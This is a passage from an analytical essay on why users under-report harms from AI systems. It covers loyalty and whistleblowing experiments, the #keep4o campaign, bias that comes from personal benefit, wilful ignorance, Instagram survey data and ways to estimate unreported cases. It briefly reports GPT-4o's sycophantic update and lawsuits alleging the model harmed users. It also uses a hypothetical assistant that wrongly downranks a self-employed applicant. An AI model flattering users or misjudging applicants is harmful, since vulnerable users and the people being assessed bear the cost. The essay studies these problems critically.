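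The request may not have caused all of that increase. Players are more likely to ask for reports when the misconduct is blatant, and an opponent who had already decided to report might have typed the word himself. Still, these opponents were probably not firmly against reporting, since so many did it after a stranger from the losing team asked.

### Loyalty against fairness

Experiments on whistleblowing test loyalty more directly, because researchers can vary how close the witness is to the offender. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, describe the decision to report someone as a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone the same, and loyalty, which requires treating one's own people better. They ran five studies with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

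In the first, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Average willingness on a seven-point scale fell from 5.3 when the offender was a stranger to 4.3 when he was a close relative. People who ranked fairness above loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Neither value predicted willingness on its own, so the preference between them seemed to matter more than how strongly a person held either.

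The researchers then tried to change that preference. They randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, before answering the same questions. Those who had argued for justice were more willing to report, averaging 4.98 against 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. The gap was 0.88 points when the offender was a relative, but only 0.11 when he was a stranger, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

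People who have just written in praise of loyalty might guess what answer the researchers want, so the team repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essay and the questions as two unrelated studies. The overall gap shrank to 0.37 points but remained statistically significant. It was again largest for relatives (0.59) and negligible for strangers (0.12), although this time the evidence that closeness changed the effect was only borderline.

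The earlier experiments all concerned imaginary offences. In the last study, 157 Mechanical Turk workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among workers on the site, completed a typing task, and then saw a careless attempt at the same task, which they believed was the previous worker's. The researchers asked whether that worker had broken the rules and whether to block him from future studies. Participants who had written about fairness judged him more harshly, averaging 4.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. The earlier experiments had found little effect when the offender was a stranger. This worker was a stranger too, but the essay had just encouraged participants to think of him as one of their own.

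People's accounts of their own past behavior are consistent with this. Researchers asked some of 135 workers to recall reporting someone they knew, and others to recall keeping quiet. Those who recalled reporting said fairness had motivated them more than loyalty, and those who recalled keeping quiet said the opposite. But loyalty is a flattering explanation for silence, and people who had wanted to avoid trouble might give that reason instead.

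Everyone in the experiments wrote in favour of either fairness or loyalty, with no neutral topic for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether thinking about loyalty discouraged reporting or thinking about fairness encouraged it. The effects were also moderate, and reviews of whistleblowing at work have found no consistent link between people's moral values and whether they report.

The results are also hard to apply to AI because reporting a brother for theft may send him to prison, whereas reporting a bad ranking gets nobody punished. Most users probably feel about as much loyalty to an assistant as to a stranger, for whom the effect was close to zero. Loyalty should matter more when the user regards the assistant as a friend or when a person is partly at fault. The letting agent sent the decorator's rejection herself, so reporting the ranking would also mean admitting a fault in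 her own work. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who have behaved questionably often denigrate those who speak out. The agent might therefore not welcome a colleague's report of the assistant's mistake.

Loyalty can also favour reporting. Waytz and colleagues point out that an employee may expose wrongdoing because she cares about her organisation and thinks exposure will improve it. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalty to a narrow group and loyalty to a wider one, and that reminding people of the wider group may make it easier to speak. On this view, the agent may excuse the mistake if she is loyal to the firm that makes her assistant, but she may feel obliged to report it if her loyalty is to a profession that prides itself on treating applicants decently.

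### Bystanders, fear and closed groups

Kwak and colleagues attribute the low rate of reporting to the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave helping to someone else. Loyalty can also keep witnesses silent, but it depends on the witness's relationship to the offender, while the bystander effect depends on how many other people could act. A direct request tends to weaken the bystander effect, which fits the result for the word "report". However, the bystander effect cannot easily explain why teammates reported offensive names less often than opponents did, because both saw the same name in the same crowd.

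Fear of retaliation depends on what the offender or his friends can do afterwards. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which the vast majority of corporate whistleblowers suffered revenge, reassignment, dismissal or distress for reporting. Anonymity should reduce silence caused by this fear, but it should do little about silence caused by loyalty or gratitude. Fear of retaliation can hardly explain the typing experiment, because the careless worker could not learn who had judged him.

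The letting agent has little to fear from the developer, but she may well be a bystander. Although nobody else saw the decorator's file, she knows that many people use the same assistant and may assume that one of them has already reported this kind of mistake. If so, she might respond well to a direct question, as the opponents in League of Legends seem to have done.

In the game, opponents could report what teammates let pass, but in a closed group everyone who sees a message is a member. Suppose each witness has a one in ten chance of reporting, independently of the others. With nine witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 61%. With the four teammates who can read a private chat, it is 34%, before allowing for any favouritism. Like-minded members of a private group also may not see the message as an offence. A conversation with an AI assistant usually has a single witness, the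 user, so if even mild loyalty keeps her from reporting, no one else is there to do it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 gave a rare chance to see what loyal users of an AI model complain about. Some users had become deeply attached to GPT-4o, whose sycophantic April update OpenAI had withdrawn. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

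*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) applies Hirschman's argument to 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Many users felt that their companion existed only in that model and could not be moved elsewhere. One wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that these users turned to voice because they had no exit. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the posts that did not.

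Loyal users complained loudly when they lost something, and the developer gave way, much as Hirschman would have predicted. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and classifying them with a language model. About 27,600 of the posts contained at least one specific demand or objection, and many contained several.

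| Demand or objection | Share of posts making any |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself or accept responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by switching models mid-conversation | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as deluded or addicted | 13% |
| Recognise broader rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
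| Make the transition fair, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |

The campaigners also spoke up for others, at least when the harm came from losing the model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, a quarter appealed to some public value, such as accessibility or equality. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) argues at length that retiring GPT-4o would harm disabled and neurodivergent users. So the simple version of the reconciliation, in which loyal people complain only about their own losses, is wrong.

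Other people said GPT-4o had harmed them or their relatives. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes 13 lawsuits that a California judge had just consolidated. They concerned ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. A support group said most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had gathered involved GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm.

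The dead and injured were all affected people, yet the campaign's press release mentions neither the lawsuits nor the deaths. It describes the claim that GPT-4o was dangerous as a way for the company to stigmatise its customers and excuse a breach of trust. To rebut the claim, it cites the campaigners' own survey of 604 people, in which 1% reported that their social lives had got worse. The campaigners could not survey the users who had died, and they did not survey their families.

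This silence is weak evidence, because neither Lai nor Wu set out to count posts about harm that GPT-4o did to other people, and neither had a category for it. Such a post could have been counted among the demands for OpenAI to take responsibility, or among the 23% of posts that Wu could not assign to any theme. Lai's categories all concerned the user's own relationship with the model, and 59% of the posts fitted none of them. The hashtag also attracts people who want to keep the model, so anyone who lost their loyalty after the news about the lawsuits was unlikely to be posting under it.

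More importantly, most campaigners could only have known about the deaths from the news, so they had not seen the model harm someone and then chosen to keep quiet. Some thought the accusations were a moral panic like the one over violent video games, and courts had not yet settled what the model had caused. This looks more like discounting harm than concealing it. Someone who believes the model saved her life has a reason to doubt that it caused someone else's death, and asking her to report problems will not remove that doubt.

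The campaign showed how loyalty can affect what a developer hears. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, and in Lai's smaller sample the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Yet when Altman took questions from the public on a livestream in October 2025, questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed all the others. The families, by contrast, complained to the company through their lawyers.

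## Personal benefit: why favoured users judge a biased system fair

A user who feels no gratitude or loyalty towards a system may still sincerely think it is fair because it has treated her well. This tendency to judge a system fairer when it decides in one's own favour is called outcome favourability bias. Someone with this bias may know that the system treats other people worse and still give it a good rating.

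Outcome favourability bias leads people to discount a harm they know about. A developer could easily confuse it with two other reasons for silence. The user may not have noticed that the system treats anyone badly, or she may suspect that it does and avoid finding out, which researchers call wilful ignorance. The letting agent, for example, may have doubted the decorator's ranking but left his file closed because checking might have meant redoing the list.

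### Passing or failing a biased test

The clearest evidence that personal benefit affects judgements of fairness comes from *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020). They told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version, the rates were nearly equal for every group, between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white workers to 14.1% for those whose race the table listed as "other".

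Workers had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, so few can have missed the table altogether. They then entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and were told whether they had passed or failed, though the researchers had assigned the results at random. Finally, the workers used a seven-point scale to rate the process on six statements about its fairness and accuracy.

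Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). For a worker who had expected to pass, the researchers' model implies these ratings:

| Worker's own result | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

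A worker who had passed a very biased test would therefore rate it as fairer than a worker who had failed an unbiased test would rate theirs. Most people's own result mattered more to them than the bias did, but the unequal table still lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 0.40 points.

The model assumes that the table lowered ratings equally among workers who passed and workers who failed, so it cannot show that those who passed cared less about bias. But it does show how their concern could disappear from the data. If a developer counted every rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale, as approval, a typical worker who passed would be counted as approving of the algorithm with or without the bias.

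Every worker received a result, so it is also impossible to tell whether passing raised the ratings or failing lowered them. If disappointment among those who failed caused the whole effect, satisfied users would give the same ratings as people with nothing at stake. Wang and colleagues also used only one table of unequal rates, and they acknowledge that larger or smaller gaps might have changed whether benefit or bias had the larger effect.

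Workers with more than a bachelor's degree barely changed their ratings in response to their own result, although there were only 70 of them. Unequal error rates lowered workers' ratings more when the algorithm's makers published details of how it worked, perhaps because openness led workers to expect better.

Wang and colleagues had expected people to put their own interests first, partly because people usually deal with algorithms in private. They cite an experiment in which people gave 75% of the resources to their group when others could see the decision, but 30% when nobody could see it. Users also give most button feedback in private. The researchers warn that anyone who uses feedback to assess an algorithm's fairness must measure outcome favourability bias or allow for it.

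*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a field experiment with real decisions, the allocation of presentation and project topics to 329 German university students. The same matching algorithm made every allocation, but lecturers told some classes that an AI had done it and others that the lecturer had. They also told some classes that the process was fair. Neither the stated decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness affected how fair students thought the process was. Students who said the result was favourable to them thought the process fairest. However, they rated favourability themselves, after the allocation, so students who already thought the process fair may have been more willing to call their topic a good one.

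In both studies, people judged a decision about themselves. The letting agent's assistant makes no decision about her, and she gains a free afternoon and a tenant who pays the rent. The effect might be weaker for her, since the assistant has never rejected her, or stronger, since she benefits from it every day, and these experiments don't show which.

### When the benefit goes to one's group

If people favour whatever helps their own group, men should think better of an algorithm that favours men. Utz (2024) tested this in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making* by asking people to imagine applying for a large bank loan. Some saw that the bank's algorithm had mistakenly lent to 10.8% of men but only 6.2% of women. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups.

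Men and women gave almost the same answer, averaging 5.20 and 5.06 on a seven-point scale. But women rated an algorithm that treated the sexes alike as more discriminatory than men did (5.00 against 4.49).

Many of the 594 participants in this first experiment misunderstood the figures. Of those shown the algorithm that favoured men, only 47% correctly identified the bias, and 29% thought it favoured women. The mistake is understandable, because a loan that somebody cannot repay may not look like a favour. Utz therefore ran a second experiment with 399 people, using a wider gap (12.8% against 4.2%) and no figures for other groups. This time 77% answered correctly, but men and women still rated the biased algorithm similarly. Among those who understood it, men averaged 5.48 and women 5.47, so confusion does not explain the absence of the expected difference.

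These results can be reconciled with those of Wang and colleagues, because nobody in Utz's experiments received a loan. A man could see that the algorithm favoured men without gaining anything himself. Belonging to a favoured group may have little effect unless the person rating the system benefits personally. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the loan was imaginary, while the Mechanical Turk workers believed their qualification was real.

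Utz suggests that men may show a subtler bias. In the first experiment, men recognised that the algorithm discriminated but found it about as permissible for the biased algorithm to decide on loans as for the unbiased one. The second experiment gives this idea little support. Among participants who had understood the figures, the algorithm's bias reduced men's ratings of permissibility by 0.64 points and women's by 0.26. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if men were protecting their advantage.

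### Who notices

Utz's participants saw the error rates, yet about half of those in the first experiment could not say who benefited. People can also miss a bias that is visible in pictures. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University built a prototype that classified facial expressions and showed people some of the images used to train it. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Another version contained only white faces.

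In three experiments, 769 people judged whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. The third experiment included equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces in the training data were Black. Even they apparently found the bias easier to overlook when the training data included no Black people.

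White participants seem not to have noticed the bias. Personal benefit is an unlikely explanation for their silence, because they had nothing to gain from a program that recognises smiles. Participants were much more likely to perceive bias when they saw the system perform worse on Black faces than on white ones. The letting agent gets no such comparison, only a ranking and a few words about each applicant. She would have to check the files of several self-employed applicants before she could recognise a pattern.

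If minority users are the first to notice a problem, averaging everyone's answers or settling raters' disagreements by majority vote may discard the most useful responses. But belonging to the disadvantaged group doesn't always make people better at detecting bias. In Utz's first experiment, women gave almost the same rating to the even-handed algorithm and the one that favoured men. They suspected even the even-handed one of bias, perhaps because they assumed algorithms often discriminate against women. In the second experiment, 75 men and 77 women correctly identified who benefited. The evidence that minority users notice more is therefore stronger for insulting portrayals of their own group than for bias shown in a table of percentages.

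### Telling people about the bias

People don't have to detect a bias themselves if someone describes it to them. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every struggling student. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four alternatives: a counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a simple rule or a weighted lottery. Overall, 63% thought the algorithm was fairer.

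The researchers then told the parents that, after a year, the district had found that the algorithm wrongly rated students who moved around a lot as low need, because it had no grades or test scores from their previous districts. These students often came from lower-income families, and the algorithm never recommended a tutor for them. After reading this, 43% of parents said the district should use the algorithm. Of those who had originally called it fairer, 37% now recommended against it.

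Parents whose children the algorithm was more likely to overlook changed their minds somewhat more often. Among the algorithm's original supporters, those with incomes below $30,000 were about 8 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes above $100,000, and those with a high-school education or less were about 10 points more likely to do so than college graduates. But these gaps are small compared with the overall change. More than a third of college graduates who had supported the algorithm also turned against it, although their children were less likely to be overlooked.

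The parents who continued to support the algorithm may still have cared about the students it failed. They had read about the algorithm's bias but not about any bias among counsellors, so they could reasonably have thought the alternative was worse. Johnson and Zhang also asked for a recommendation immediately after describing the bias, which probably made all parents more likely to reject the algorithm. Someone who reads about the same problem in a newspaper and goes back to work may react less strongly.

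Wang and colleagues thought that education might help people look beyond their own interests, because the most educated workers barely responded to their own result. Johnson and Zhang found, contrary to their expectations, that more educated parents responded less to harm to others. They attribute this to those parents being further from the harm. If that is right, education may make people less resentful of their own bad results without making them more concerned about a stranger's.

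Even people in favoured groups object to bias when it is described bluntly enough. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described hiring and bail algorithms to 1,193 people. One version gave priority to members of groups that such decisions had historically favoured, even over equally qualified applicants or defendants with similar records. Participants condemned it regardless of their politics, race or gender.

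However, the descriptions did not name the groups, and participants had nothing to gain from the algorithms. They also disagreed about algorithms that prioritised historically marginalised groups, partly because they had different ideas of who was marginalised. A person can therefore oppose discrimination in principle but fail to recognise it in a particular case. The letting agent might agree that an assistant should never discriminate, yet regard a low ranking for a self-employed decorator as ordinary caution.

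### Choosing not to know

People who would object to a harm if they knew about it have a reason not to look. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006) with a game in which one player, the chooser, decides how much money both players get. In the basic version, the chooser can take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave the other player $5. When choosers knew both players' payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

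Other choosers played a version with hidden information. A coin toss decided which of two sets of payoffs applied:

| Payoffs | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Chooser $6, receiver $1 | Chooser $5, receiver $5 |
| Interests agree | Chooser $6, receiver $5 | Chooser $5, receiver $1 |

The chooser could see that A paid her $6 and B paid her $5, but not what the receiver would get. She could click a button to find out for free, or choose without clicking.

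A chooser who wanted to be generous had a good reason to click. If she took A without looking, the receiver would get $1 or $5 with equal probability, or $3 on average. If she looked and chose the better option for the receiver, he would get $5 every time. Her own average would fall only from $6 to $5.50, because she would give up a dollar half the time.

Yet 44% of choosers never clicked, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research that followed. When the players' interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers picked the equal split, half the share among those who knew the payoffs from the start. Every chooser in that situation who had not clicked took the $6.

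Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether some people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payoffs and one that did not. Opening either took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Just over half of the choosers still opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The share choosing the equal split fell from 78% when the payoffs were known to 22% when they were hidden, though the experiment involved only 54 students, half of them receivers.

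*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis, found the same result in 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people who had played versions of the game. About 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common as a result. However, Grossman and Hua found that the share of participants who remained ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and they cite Norwegian experiments that did not find the usual effect.

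Some people avoid information even when they have no selfish choice to excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a condition in which the chooser's payoff went to another participant, so the chooser could not gain by remaining ignorant. In four studies, 62% to 72% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% to 55% avoided it when it was not.

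By this comparison, the wish to seem decent, to oneself or to others, explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the usual game. Some of the rest probably comes from laziness, inattention or confusion. In a variant where the chooser's own payoff never changed, Exley and Kessler cut avoidance from 47% to 25% by making participants say whether they wanted the information before choosing an option.

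The letting agent has more innocent reasons for not looking than these participants did. Reading a file takes her minutes, while they needed only a second to click a button. They also knew there was an even chance of a conflict, whereas she may have no idea that the assistant misreads bank statements. Her ignorance is wilful only if she suspects a problem and leaves the file closed to avoid dealing with it.

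### How to tell the silences apart

An experiment could separate users who do not notice a harm from those who discount it and those who keep quiet about it. Researchers could plant a mistake in an assistant's ranking of applicants, such as "income not verified" beside an applicant whose bank statements show his income, and ask letting agents to review the ranking. The agents could correct the ranking and use a button to report problems.

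Half the agents, chosen at random, would have to click to open an applicant's file, while the other half would see the bank statements beside the ranking. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign the bonus for leaving the ranking unchanged to either the agent or a stranger. The bonus would not depend on speed, so opening a file would cost an agent nothing unless she then changed the ranking.

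Afterwards, the researchers would pay each agent for correctly naming any applicant whose file contradicted the ranking. Agents who could not name the decorator would not have noticed the mistake. If agents opened fewer files when they received the bonus themselves than when a stranger received it, that would be evidence of wilful ignorance. Leaving files closed even when a stranger received the bonus would suggest inattention or lack of effort instead.

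To measure discounting, the researchers would ask agents how serious the mistake was and compare the answers of those who stood to gain with the answers of those who did not. They should compare only agents who saw the bank statements automatically. Among agents who had to click to see them, those most tempted by the bonus might never have opened the file, and leaving them out would make the effect of personal benefit look too small.

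An agent who named the decorator, called the mistake serious and still did not report it would count as withholding. Some silent agents might call the mistake trivial only to justify having said nothing, which would make withholding look like discounting. The researchers could check for this by asking a random half of the agents to rate the mistake before they had a chance to report it. Asking early might prompt some of them to report, since a question's wording and timing can counter some of these effects. The researchers would therefore have to count reports separately in the two halves.

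## Complaint counts and harm rates: how silence distorts the data

Developers seldom run experiments like that one, and what they usually have is a count of the reports that users send. The count depends on harm, but also on what users notice and what they do about it:

reports = outputs × share that harm someone × share of those the user notices × share of noticed cases the user reports

The developer knows the number of reports and the number of outputs, but none of the three shares. An agent who never opens the decorator's file, because she is in a hurry or would rather not know, lowers the share noticed. An agent who thinks the mistake is trivial, or keeps quiet out of gratitude or loyalty, lowers the share reported. The formula leaves out mistaken reports, which would add to the count.

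### How reports can fall while harm rises

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs for letting agents in a month, and 10,000 of them harm an applicant. (The numbers are invented.) The agents notice 20% of these cases and report 1% of those they notice, so they file 20 reports. Another 5,000 outputs annoy the agents themselves, for instance by cutting a list short. They notice all of these and report 5%, so they file 250 reports. Harm to applicants is twice as common as annoyance but makes up only 7% of the reports. A developer who assumed that agents also report 5% of harms to applicants would infer from the 20 reports that the assistant had harmed 400 applicants.

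Now the developer releases an update that halves the annoyance and doubles the harm to applicants, perhaps because the assistant no longer asks agents to check documents.

| | Harm to applicants | Annoyance to agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs before the update | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Reports before | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| Bad outputs after the update | 20,000 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
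| Reports after | 40 | 125 | 165 |

Reports fall by 39% while bad outputs rise by 50%. An A/B test that compared total reports would also make the update look better. Random assignment makes both groups of agents equally likely to report any given kind of problem, but the two versions produce different kinds of problems.

Each annoying output generates 0.05 reports on average, and each output that harms an applicant generates 0.002, so one annoyed agent adds as many reports to the total as 25 harmed applicants. The update removed 2,500 annoying outputs, so it could have harmed another 62,500 applicants without raising the number of reports.

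Sorting the reports by type would help, because those about applicants double from 20 to 40. But some products' forms have no suitable category, and smaller changes are hard to detect when counts are low. If agents send 20 such reports in an average month, the monthly count will usually vary between 12 and 29 by chance alone. A 25% rise in harm would raise the average only to 25, which is within that range.

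The number of complaints can also rise because the product has improved. If the developer started showing bank statements beside each ranking, agents might notice 80% of the harm to applicants instead of 20%. At the same reporting rate, they would send 80 reports instead of 20, even though the assistant was making no more mistakes and agents were now correcting some of them.

### Survey answers and reports at Instagram

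Surveys can show how much user reports leave out. Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram. In his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, he said that 51% of surveyed Instagram users had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users had reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Among a million users, that would mean 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 who reported it and about 100 who got the content removed.

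Béjar had given Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the same figures in an October 2021 email, which appears in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. He did not explain in the email how the 1% was measured. The 51% probably comes from a summer 2021 survey, which Instagram (2024) described in an internal presentation that became a court exhibit. Researchers asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one in the past week.

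The list included bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also app crashes and too many advertisements, so the 51% is not a rate of serious harm. Few people would report a post because the app had crashed, so the 1% may be lower than it would be for harassment alone. The 51% would presumably have been higher, though, if the researchers had asked everyone about all 22 issues.

Many of the survey questions were about things that had happened to the respondents themselves, though some were about seeing other people bullied or discriminated against. Those witnesses generally had nothing to gain from what they saw. The survey therefore didn't directly measure how often someone like the letting agent, who benefits from the assistant that harms the decorator, reports harm. She is unlikely to report more readily than people who were upset by something that happened to them, but the survey can't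 show how much less readily she would.

Many users had dealt with the problem without reporting it. When Instagram asked users what they had done about a bad experience, the most common answer was blocking or muting the account, followed by closing the app. Blocking solves the problem for one user, much as correcting an AI scribe's note protects one patient. A platform can count blocks as well as reports, but a block doesn't come with an explanation.

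The removal rate is low partly because the rules allow much of what people report. Bejar testified that, during his earlier period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. A moderator who applied the rules correctly would have left most of that content up, however much it had upset someone.

Meta prefers to measure how much of what people see is banned content. One of its data scientists told a New Mexico jury that the figure for teenagers on Instagram is 0.35% (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*). This is compatible with a high rate of bad experiences, because it is a share of views, while the survey measured a share of people over a week. If banned posts were scattered at random, a teenager who looked at 200 posts in a week would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9965²⁰⁰). They probably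 cluster in certain feeds, which would lower that chance.

If an AI assistant wrongly marks down 1% of rental applications at random, a renter who applies for 20 flats screened by it has about an 18% chance of being wrongly marked down at least once. The chance is much higher for a self-employed renter if the assistant regularly misreads self-employed people's files. A developer who sees only the 1% rate may think the problem is small.

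Survey figures can also be wrong. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition (Rozen, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*). In one example, Béjar's email gave 24.4% as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that was the share among those who had had at least one bad experience of any kind. Since 54.1% of the age group had had such an experience, the share of all 13- to 15-year-olds was about 13%, the figure Béjar used later.

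People also misremember when things happened. Meta's survey teams included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" so that respondents would not report older experiences as if they had happened in the past week. Such errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap, though. Even if nine in ten people who said yes were wrong, and all the reports came from the rest, only 10% of the real cases would have led to a report.

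Several American states took Meta to trial in August 2026 over harm to young users. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) describes Béjar telling the court that internal surveys had highlighted risks to teenagers. Meta's lawyer argued that the company had tried to address the risks and had not deceived the public about them. The company settled within days without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement requires Meta to give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and to respond within six hours, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. If more teenagers report as a result, reports could rise even while harm falls, so the number of reports would be a poor test of whether the settlement works. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Béjar argues that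 someone independent must measure the harm young people experience. The settlement provides for an independent auditor, but the public will probably not see the auditor's data.

### Side effects and hospital records

Medical researchers can sometimes check reports against records instead of relying on people's memories. In many countries, health workers can report suspected side effects of medicines to a national or regional system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then worked out how many had been reported to such a system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

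A median reporting rate of 6% implies about 17 cases for every report, but the studies differ too much to multiply every count by that number. 100 reports would stand for about 560 side effects if 82% went unreported, and for 5,000 if 98% did. A developer who used the median for an AI product would have even less idea whether it was right.

Serious side effects were not consistently more likely to be reported. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, a median of 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious side effects was still 95%.

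Under-reporting can start with a failure to notice. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 82 of the 132 health professionals surveyed said they had always reported suspected side effects when they became aware of them. But 43 of those 82 had never reported one because, they said, they had never recognised one. Reminding those 43 to report would achieve little unless they also learned what to look for. Similarly, a letting agent may report every mistake she finds but find none because she never opens a file.

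Reviewing medical records doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm at the time or choosing to report it. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in an article on a way of reviewing patients' charts called the Global Trigger Tool, compared three ways of finding injuries caused by medical care among 795 patients at three American hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4 injuries, and an automated check of the codes on patients' discharge records found 35. The third method, the Global Trigger Tool, found 354. Trained reviewers searched each patient's chart for triggers, such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and investigated any they found. A doctor then checked their conclusions.

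All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so the tiny number of reports does not seem to reflect a general lack of interest in safety. Staff were not saving their reports for the worst cases either, since the reporting systems captured none of the eight fatal injuries.

Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury from care that needed further monitoring or treatment, preventable or not, and a nurse might reasonably not file an incident report about a known complication. All the researchers were also affiliated with the institute that developed the chart-review method and partly funded the study. However, a local team at one hospital independently reviewed everything on file about the same patients. Compared with that fuller review, the chart method had identified 94.9% of the patients with at least one injury, and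 the voluntary reports had identified none.

### Estimating what two sources both missed

Reviewers can't find an injury that nobody wrote down, so a second source has gaps of its own. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, uses the overlap between two sources to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose one source finds 40 harmful outputs, another finds 60, and 12 appear in both. The second source has found 12 of the first one's 40 cases, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the cases there are, the total must be:

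40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two sources together contain 88 different cases, so by this estimate another 112 appear in neither. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the estimate that corrects for small samples, which here gives 41 × 61 / 13 − 1, or about 191. With only 12 cases in both sources, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 118 to 265.

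The Dutch study lists four conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to tell when two records describe the same case, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. Researchers also need to know how many cases the sources share, which Classen and colleagues did not publish. Their three counts add up to 393, the total number of injuries, so either the methods never found the same injury or the researchers credited each injury to a single method.

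Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the two sources share 1.5 times as many cases as chance would produce, the formula gives the true total divided by 1.5. In the example, the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 300.

The result is worse when neither source can detect some of the cases. Suppose there are 400 harmful outputs, and half leave no trace that either source could pick up. Of the other 200, the first source finds 20% and the second independently finds 30%. That again produces 40 cases, 60 cases and an overlap of 12, so no one could tell from those numbers that 200 cases are missing.

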